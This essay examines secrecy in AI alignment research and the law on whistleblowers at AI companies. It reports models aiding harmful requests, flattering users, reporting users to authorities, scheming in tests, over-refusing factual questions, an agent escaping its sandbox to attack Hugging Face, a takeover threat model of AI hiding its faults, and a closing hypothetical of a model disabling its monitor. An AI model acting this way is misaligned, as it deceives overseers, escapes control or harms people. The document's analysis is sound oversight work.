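The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to give its competitors a tool for catching up. Scarce chips came up in ten interviews. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a company would gain more by using the model than by renting it out. Security concerns, including the risk that rivals would distil the model, came up in six interviews.

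On the other side, people in ten interviews mentioned the need for revenue and investment. A start-up founder said that companies have to raise huge sums every year and that "holding a model back is expensive". A company could also sell a weaker copy and keep the full model for itself.

The reasons participants gave are more informative than the percentages. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or earlier participants' recommendations. One author devised the categories, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus among AI researchers. But some participants had seen how companies make these decisions, and they described commercial reasons for secrecy that would apply even to a company that did not want to hide a danger.

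### Repeated and lost findings

Companies almost certainly keep some safety research to themselves. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) that much of the work on alignment testing happens inside companies like their own, which publish it late or not at all. They thought this limited the exchange of ideas and allowed blind spots to develop. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work remained unpublished.

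The reasons why work goes unpublished are much less certain, and innocent ones may explain most cases. Writing a paper takes time that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many internal results are small improvements that seem too minor to publish. Researchers at Anthropic have said that they were generally free to publish, and that they weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of publishing it. A company may also withhold work to avoid bad publicity or new regulation, or to stop competitors from copying a selling point, but an outsider cannot distinguish these motives from a lack of time.

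Nobody has measured how much work secrecy causes researchers to repeat, which would require comparing the unpublished projects of several companies. Repetition is also useful, because a result that two teams obtain with different methods is more credible than a result from one. But this benefit depends on somebody comparing the results, so if two companies independently discover the same fault and neither publishes, neither gains any confidence from the other's result.

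Some findings spread without being published. Researchers at different companies talk to each other, and those who change employers take their general knowledge with them, as Jan Leike and John Schulman did when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. This exchange favours people who live near the companies and know their staff. It is unlikely to help an academic in another country or a developer in China.

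### Unchecked errors

Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding errors, but publication doesn't ensure that anyone looks for them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten published alignment papers for signs of good scientific practice. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

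This was a small pilot in which one person classified the papers. Statistically, the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28 per cent. The method would also miss replications published after the paper. The result still suggests that independent checking is uncommon in alignment research generally. If so, greater openness would achieve less than its supporters may expect unless someone also paid people to check the work.

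A company can also have its work checked by outsiders without publishing everything. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR reviewed the reasoning. Errors are therefore more likely to go unnoticed in work that only its authors have seen than in work that a company shows to a capable outsider who is free to criticise it.

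### Publication review and unwelcome results

Before researchers at a large company can publish a paper, other staff usually review it for trade secrets, legal problems and dangerous details. The same review also lets the company block a paper because it is embarrassing. Outsiders don't see a blocked paper, whatever the reason for blocking it.

The best-known evidence concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists said the changes were meant to protect the company's lead. Márquez writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that generative AI papers the company considered strategic had to wait six months. A current researcher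 told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company now publishing the 2017 paper on the Transformer, the Google design on which OpenAI based its GPT models.

The scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile.

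DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. In the reply as ITdaily reports it, the company did not deny stopping particular papers. The four outlets all rely on the same Financial Times article, so they do not confirm the main claim independently, but seven sources and the company's partial admission make it credible.

It is less clear how much these rules affected alignment research. Most examples concern commercial models' performance or methods that a rival could copy. In the same year, DeepMind published a roughly 100-page account of its approach to AGI safety. The reported block on papers about vulnerabilities is the most worrying example for safety, because users of the affected systems would have benefited from knowing about the faults.

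A former policy researcher at OpenAI has described an approval process that gained more and more steps and made it much harder to publish a problem without a solution. This is one anonymous account, and a former colleague from the technical staff remembered the Superalignment team as mostly free to publish. If the first account is right, the process would tend to exclude warnings about faults that nobody yet knows how to fix, and these may be the most important warnings in alignment.

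Fear of bad publicity can also discourage companies from publishing safety research, even where no formal rule restricts it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in extreme test scenarios, sometimes contacted the authorities or the press about apparent wrongdoing by its users. News coverage largely treated this as a defect of Claude. A few months later, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues reported that every model they had tested from OpenAI and Anthropic occasionally did the same, and that Claude Opus 4 did so only modestly more often than the others. Anthropic had received the bad publicity because it looked for the behaviour and published what it found, so another company could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to look for such behaviour in its own models.

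Companies still publish results that reflect badly on them, as OpenAI did with Astra's reduced monitorability. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some unwelcome results are never published, but it does not show what proportion.

### Learning from other companies' failures

Makers of self-driving cars are a useful parallel, because they compete on safety and each learns from its own crashes. In April 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues investigated why these companies rarely share crash data. They found that the companies treated knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage, a barrier that earlier research had missed.

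AI developers have the same incentive to keep safety methods secret when customers will pay for safety. A business wants a coding agent that does not delete its files or use its computers for unauthorised tasks, so a method that prevents this is worth keeping from rivals. The incentive is weaker for research on catastrophes. A customer gains little from choosing the supplier least likely to cause one, since the harm would fall on everyone, including people who never bought the product. A developer therefore loses few sales by sharing this research, but the research also brings in little money to cover its cost.

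Failures are harder to share than methods because disclosing them carries legal and reputational risks. Other developers could learn a good deal from OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack, but Hugging Face had already disclosed it. A better test of openness is what companies tell each other about near misses that no outsider has noticed, but there is little public evidence on this.

The main channel for sharing safety information between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how it works are public. It is therefore unclear how many serious failures the members warn each other about. The agreement leaves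 out xAI, the Chinese developers and academic researchers.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-evaluation

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its own models so that the other could test how the models themselves behaved.

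Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used a version of Claude as an auditor. The auditor invented scenarios, played the user and simulated the surroundings in long conversations, and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Another copy of Claude scored about 1,000 of these conversations and 250 longer ones, and staff read some of the results. On most tests o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, often giving detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks, sometimes after only a direct question. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

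OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at keeping to their standing instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused as many as 70 per cent of questions, which avoided false answers but made the models less useful. In scheming tests, which look for deceptive behaviour, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off.

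The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic produced some new knowledge, though perhaps less than the publicity suggested. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. It thought the unusual scenarios were valuable because its own staff had concentrated on other things. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues similarly said that there are too many possible test scenarios for any single team to explore. They also said that Anthropic had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results.

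The exercise showed that rivals could examine each other's released models and publish criticism without a public quarrel, but it did not solve the problem of outdated models. Neither company gave the other an unreleased model, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out. Anthropic could not use tests that depended on reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning. Each company had also built its tools around its own models, so neither presented the results as an exact ranking.

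Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* together. They were able to warn about a weakness common to reasoning models without revealing any company's designs, and a joint warning from competitors is harder to dismiss as an attack on a rival. However, the paper could not bind the researchers' employers, and OpenAI reportedly went on to use the kind of architecture they had warned about.

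### Antitrust law

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. It can also apply when they exchange commercially sensitive information. Felstead argues that the possibility of an investigation may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even when their plans would turn out to be lawful.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Felstead lists, among the possible forms of cooperation, testing each other's models, reporting incidents, exchanging alignment methods, sharing computing power and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. A pause looks riskiest, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. A report on how an agent escaped from its sandbox should be much easier to defend, because it contains little that would help companies coordinate prices or output.

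In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. American companies could previously consult joint guidelines from 2000, in which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission recognised that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, but the two agencies withdrew them in 2024. Felstead proposes new guidance or legislation to protect responsible cooperation.

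The legal worry does not explain all of the secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic were direct competitors when they tested each other's models, and they announced it. Antitrust law also does not stop a company from publishing its own safety research without any agreement with its rivals. If a company cites the law as a reason not to tell its rivals about a failure, it is fair to ask why it does not publish the failure instead.

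### The argument for secrecy

Someone can accept much of the case against secrecy and still think that companies should withhold some alignment research. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some alignment findings also make models more capable, so publishing them helps every developer to move faster.
2. Some findings help attackers, or misaligned models, to get round safeguards.
3. A published test loses value because developers may train later models on it.
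4. In such cases, the harm from publishing is greater than the benefit to research.

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback supports the claim about capability. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to align models with human wishes, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the profits paid for more capable models. People still dispute whether its invention did more good than harm. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily judge, raises the same difficulty because better supervision can also improve training.

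This is a serious reason for caution, but secrecy deals with only part of the problem. A company that withholds such a method can still use it to build more capable models itself. Its rivals move more slowly, but they also go without whatever safety the method provides. If the company is concerned about the overall speed of development, it should explain why its own use of the method is acceptable.

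Publishing working jailbreaks or the exact weaknesses of a monitor can clearly help attackers. This usually justifies delaying publication, since the details become less dangerous once developers have fixed the fault. The argument does not apply to a finding such as the sycophancy of GPT-4.1, which gives attackers little help.

Tests lose value once they are published, particularly fixed lists of questions. Even so, at the time of the cross-evaluation Anthropic was preparing its evaluation materials for wide release, including the SHADE-Arena benchmark and the auditing agent. An agent that invents new scenarios loses less value when published than a fixed list does, because a model cannot simply memorise the answers. Developers can also keep a few tests private as a check on the public ones. Another worry is that models may learn bad behaviour from papers about misaligned AI. Alex Turner,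 an alignment researcher who takes this possibility seriously, doubts that researchers could change much by censoring themselves, given the trillions of other words in the training data.

The argument's final premise, which weighs the harms, depends most on trust. Most people would agree with the company about a detailed jailbreak. But when a method improves both safety and performance, the answer depends on how much weight a person gives to the company's commercial lead, and the company makes that decision.

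### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Another argument for secrecy is that news of a breakthrough makes rivals hurry. Kokotajlo used to accept this argument but changed his mind. In his April 2025 essay, AGI means an AI system at least as good as the best person at every intellectual task. He expects the first company that builds one to keep it secret for some months, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention, while using it to develop more powerful systems.

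Under secret development, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo distinguishes faults that people can find and repair from faults that lead a system to conceal them. He argues that a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic once a system has wide permissions and is more capable than the people who check it. He thinks the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned system that its owners believe is aligned. If the system did turn out to be aligned, its owners would still hold more power than any small group has had before.

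He gave up his earlier view because he now thinks rivals are already racing about as fast as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of an American breakthrough through spying, whether or not the American public knows. In that case, secrecy would keep the news from potential critics at home but not from the competitor it is supposed to hinder.

AI Futures Project proposes a compromise that keeps the model's weights secret. A company would publish its internal models' scores on important tests, maintain a public safety case, and let its staff criticise the safety case online without prior approval. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it uses internally. Kokotajlo estimates that this would multiply the brainpower applied to the problem by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He admits that bad actors would also learn some things sooner,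 and says he is not confident in his argument and even less confident in any particular policy.

The argument is most persuasive about the danger of relying on a small group, as OpenAI's slowness to notice the July escape illustrates. The claim that a company could keep AGI secret for months is weaker. Kokotajlo concedes that this claim would fail if training required, for example, millions of conversations with customers. Closely guarded secrets also leak, as Astra's design did. Three of the people Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies could keep such an advantage secret for long, and seven expected a government to step in.

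Giving 10,000 researchers access safely would be difficult. Some would be careless, and a model with its filters relaxed for testing could do serious damage if misused. Governments may also object. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a restricted version, Mythos 5, to trusted partners for testing. Sherwood News reported that days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company responded by turning off both models for everyone. Access for a much smaller group of vetted outsiders would be easier to defend, but it would lose much of the variety that Kokotajlo hopes to gain.

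### Publishing evidence and withholding methods

Navaie suggests a way to separate what outsiders need to check a claim from what a rival could copy. Drug makers publish trial plans, side-effect data and planned statistical analyses, but not their manufacturing processes. An AI developer could likewise publish how it tested a model and what went wrong while keeping its training methods secret. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, to which the table adds examples from alignment work.

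| Level | What the developer releases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, and combined results | A test of how readable a model's reasoning is |
| Public with redactions | The same material without dangerous or capability-related details | A study of jailbreaks without the working prompts |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders under agreed terms | Full records of an agent's escape |
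| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay, with the rest to follow | A weakness in a monitor that staff are still repairing |

The amount of evidence required would depend on how the claim was used. A researcher with an early idea would only have to label speculation, list the main uncertainties and declare any conflict of interest. A company using a result to justify releasing a model would normally have to meet the full standard, including an independent attempt to break the result.

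Navaie also tries to stop companies from using danger as a pretext for secrecy. A committee would have to record who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction would prevent it, which level of disclosure applies and when to reconsider the decision. Its members would sign a public entry stating what kind of material they had withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the people hearing the challenge would have to be new to the case. A company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert for less important claims that involved trade secrets, but a claim to have reduced catastrophic risk would always need a named external reviewer.

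This would be a clear improvement on informal decisions that leave no public trace. Separating evidence from method also looks practical for many alignment findings. The cross-evaluation reported how often models misbehaved, and in what circumstances, without explaining how either company had trained them. Separating the two is harder when the method is part of the evidence, as with Astra's architecture, and such a case would need controlled access.

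The comparison with medicine also leaves out why drug makers disclose so much. Journals and governments began to insist on it after companies had published favourable trials and withheld unfavourable ones. Navaie's code would be voluntary unless journals, funders or regulators adopted it, and a company that disliked a result could choose not to write it up, so no committee would consider it. In medicine, companies must register a trial before it starts, which reduces this problem. Navaie wants alignment researchers to register their important experiments in the same way, so that outsiders would know which results to ask for.

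## What staff may say: contracts and whistleblower law

When a company decides not to publish a result, the staff who produced it still know about it. Whether they can safely tell anyone depends on what they signed when they joined or left, and on which reports the law protects.

### Three kinds of contract term

A confidentiality duty forbids an employee from revealing non-public information, usually both during and after her employment. A non-disparagement clause forbids her from criticising the employer, sometimes for life, even if everything she says is already public. An equity condition makes her shares depend on signing or keeping to such terms.

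Suppose an alignment researcher knows that her company's monitor misses most sabotage. The confidentiality duty stops her from publishing the figures, but she could still say that she would not release the model, and people would take notice because of her job. A non-disparagement clause stops her from saying that too. An equity condition can keep her quiet even if she believes no court would enforce the other terms, because testing them might cost her most of her savings.

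Confidentiality duties also tend to cover far more than trade secrets. William Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* counts anything non-public as confidential information, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. News of a failed safety test usually belongs in this wider category, since it may embarrass the company but would seldom help a rival build the model.

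### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, it forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

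The secrecy term made the other terms more effective. If a former researcher said nothing about OpenAI's safety work, outsiders could not tell whether she had no complaints or was bound by contract not to voice them, and she was not allowed to explain her silence.

The equity condition was the most unusual part, because vested shares normally belong to the employee. According to Business Insider, Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take them back was "egregious and unusual".

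Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put that equity at nearly $2 million. They write that the law offered him little protection and that OpenAI backed down because of the press coverage.

Sam Altman apologised within days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. Vox then published leaked documents, including incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 that Altman had signed. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that he probably had known, since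 he and other senior executives had signed documents that made former employees' equity conditional. His signature is weaker evidence than this conclusion implies, because chief executives sign papers they have not read closely, but it does mean that the terms were not the work of a junior administrator.

OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also said it would remove those terms from its standard exit papers.

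The threat of losing their shares could have kept former OpenAI employees quiet even though, as Altman pointed out, the company never took anyone's. If a threat keeps people quiet, the company has no reason to carry it out. Nobody has established how many former employees had something to say about safety and kept it to themselves.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Whistleblower Network News counted 11 signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

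The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments about them. Until governments can oversee the companies properly, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account, but their contracts allow them to complain only to the company itself. The letter asked companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
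2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns about risk openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because it means tolerating some leaks. The signatories limited it by saying that staff should release no more confidential information than necessary and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should try that first. The letter leaves open who decides whether the process is adequate or has failed, and an employee and her employer will probably disagree about this in the cases where it matters.

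All four commitments were also voluntary.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years later a similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could never criticise the company. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month, also over military work, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and makes no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. He said he had complained about the clause in a formal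 protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

Neither of them had resigned over alignment, but the clause also applies to a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe. Liguori's interview led other British staff to look up their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". Two current employees spoke anonymously to The Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. NDTV reports that one of them said the public often learns about harms from AI only because an insider speaks.

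Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new employees to remove the part of the clause that continues after they leave.

New employees may therefore criticise Google once they have left, but not while they work there. Older contracts still contain a lifetime ban, though Google has promised not to use it against former staff. Google has not said whether it will amend these contracts. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that promising not to apply a term is not the same as deleting it. A researcher who wants to speak in 2030 would have to trust that Google's managers still felt bound by a message from 2026.

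One employee doubted that a court would enforce the clause and concluded that its purpose must be to intimidate people. That may be unfair to whoever put it there, since companies often reuse old contract templates without much thought. Leaving the clause in place after Kirsch's complaint and the protests is harder to excuse. If Google doesn't intend to enforce it, the company would lose very little by releasing everyone from it in writing.

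Google says that it encourages open discussion of safety and that staff can take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels. Because those channels rely on leaders being willing to act, they don't help an employee who believes the leaders are the problem.

### The employer's case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to limit what their staff reveal. Spider's Web, which is sympathetic to the protesters, argues that criticising her employer does not make an employee impartial. She may misjudge the risk, know only part of the context, or object to a lawful decision. For example, a researcher who sees one failed test may not know that another team has since fixed the fault.

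Confidentiality can also help safety work directly. Alignment staff need to write frankly about what might go wrong with a model. If they expect their messages to appear in a newspaper, they may stop putting doubts in writing, which would leave internal reviewers with less information.

This is a sound case for a confidentiality duty with exceptions for serious danger. It is a much weaker case for a non-disparagement clause, which also bans criticism that reveals nothing confidential, and a company can answer mistaken critics in public. An employer might defend taking back equity from someone who sells trade secrets to a rival, but OpenAI's condition also covered people who criticised the company or declined to sign. The Right to Warn signatories accepted most of the argument for protecting trade secrets, so the main disagreement is about safety information that is confidential but has little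 commercial value.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

Whistleblower laws usually follow scandals. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in the United States, the Enron fraud led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Laws that arise this way mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worries alignment staff is legal. A company generally breaks no law by training a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, or by releasing one that failed an alignment test, unless a statute required the model to pass.

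The US has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's also covers dangers to public health and safety.

Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the attack on Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. Before the attack, when a warning is most useful, she could have reported only a weak sandbox and her opinion about what the agents might do. She would have had something that looked like a crime to point to only after it happened.

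The table sets out the main laws that now apply to AI staff, and the bill before the US Congress.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee, but not contractors | A violation of law, including of SB 53 | Damages, court orders and an easier burden of proof |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
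| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | Information that tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or the concealment of any of these | Contract terms that prevent such reports are void, and the worker can claim compensation for retaliation |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors and others with a working connection to the company | Breaches of the AI Act | A ban on retaliation, with the employer having to justify any harm to the person |
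| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A claim for retaliation within six years |

### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and has extra rules for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It also extends the state's whistleblower protection beyond reports of illegal acts to reports of some dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the result as two levels of protection.

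Any employee may report a violation of law, which now includes a breach of the new duties that SB 53 creates. For instance, a large developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. According to FindLaw, this means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's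 control.

A researcher who wanted to warn in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents might leave their sandbox would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could cause harm on that scale. She might have had it, since the agents were skilled at hacking. But a careful researcher might also have stayed silent because she could not quantify the damage.

Covered employees may report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports, and must tell covered employees about their rights. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and tell directors and officers about the reports every quarter, except that a director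 or officer accused in a report need not be told about it. At OpenAI, this channel would give alignment staff a route to the board that does not depend on the chief executive.

Critics say that SB 53 protects too few people. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee narrow and the standard for a critical safety incident unprecedented. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The Institute for Law & AI objects in particular that the law excludes contractors and outside evaluation firms. AI companies often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models.

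It is still uncertain how many employees qualify. The Institute thinks the wording probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps everyone in information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. But a court could limit it to the few people who deal with catastrophic risk. An alignment researcher who runs tests for deception would very probably qualify. A pretraining researcher who notices something alarming in a training run probably would not, though she may be the first to see it. The people responsible for a risk may be the best judges of it, which is one argument for the restriction, but this is a better reason to take their reports more seriously than to leave their colleagues unprotected.

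Lawyers also disagree about the penalties for retaliation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) warns employers of civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Institute for Law & AI says this limit applies to SB 53's other duties, and the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. The Institute's reading fits the law's text better, because the section on employees contains no million-dollar penalty. A $10,000 fine would be too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so any deterrent has to come from lawsuits by employees.

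The California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. This protects the employees who make them, but it also means that the public may never learn of the danger. The attorney general has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law is broader in one respect. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker can make a protected disclosure about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law and fewer than 50 people are at risk. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show the danger.

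Under section 43J of *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer is void "in so far as" it tries to stop her from making a protected disclosure. Google therefore cannot use the DeepMind clause to stop a protected disclosure, even though Kirsch says the clause makes no exception for one. But section 43J voids a term only to that extent, so the rest of the clause may remain valid. A general opinion, such as that Google moves too fast, may also not count as a disclosure of information.

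The legal test also depends on who receives the information. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, warns in *43J* that the section is "not a magic bullet". A worker can tell her employer fairly safely, but she must meet further conditions to be protected if she goes to a regulator, and protection is much harder to get if she goes to the press. AI staff have the added difficulty that Britain has no dedicated AI regulator.

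If the employer punishes a protected disclosure, the worker can bring a claim in an employment tribunal. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that she does not have to show she acted in good faith, so she keeps the protection even if she has a grudge against her manager. A newer law, the Employment Rights Act 2025, will void some secrecy agreements. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, this provision covers only harassment and discrimination, starts in 2027 and leaves existing agreements alone, so it will not release DeepMind's staff from theirs.

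In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The EU protects a wider range of people than California does. The directive covers contractors and job applicants, and it forbids retaliation against a whistleblower's relatives. The Institute for Law & AI thinks protecting relatives would matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The EU's rules cover a narrower range of reports than Britain's, because they generally exclude dangers that break no EU rule. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a dangerous model will often involve a possible breach.

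### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give AI staff in every US state the kind of protection that federal employees already have. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Courts have applied that standard for decades without requiring a catastrophe, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, so it is much easier to meet than SB 53's. The bill would also stop companies from requiring staff to take whistleblowing disputes to private arbitration, where the public would not hear of them.

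The bill has wide support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists a letter from 22 groups to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described the bill as pending on 5 November.

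The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That may help, but Crowell & Moring caution in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the timing of any AI law is uncertain because Congress will be Democratic and the president Republican.

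Congress could also weaken California's existing protection for employees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on catastrophic risk, would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules. It is unclear whether this would include SB 53's protection for employees. According to Lau and colleagues, one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it in November to override only weaker state laws.

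### A safety report that omits a failed test

Suppose a company tests whether its new model tries to switch off the software that monitors it, and the model tries in 6 per cent of runs. In its published safety report, the company describes only tests that the model passed and concludes that the risk of losing control of the model is low. An alignment researcher who worked on the failed test notices the omission, but her contract makes the result confidential and forbids her to criticise the company.

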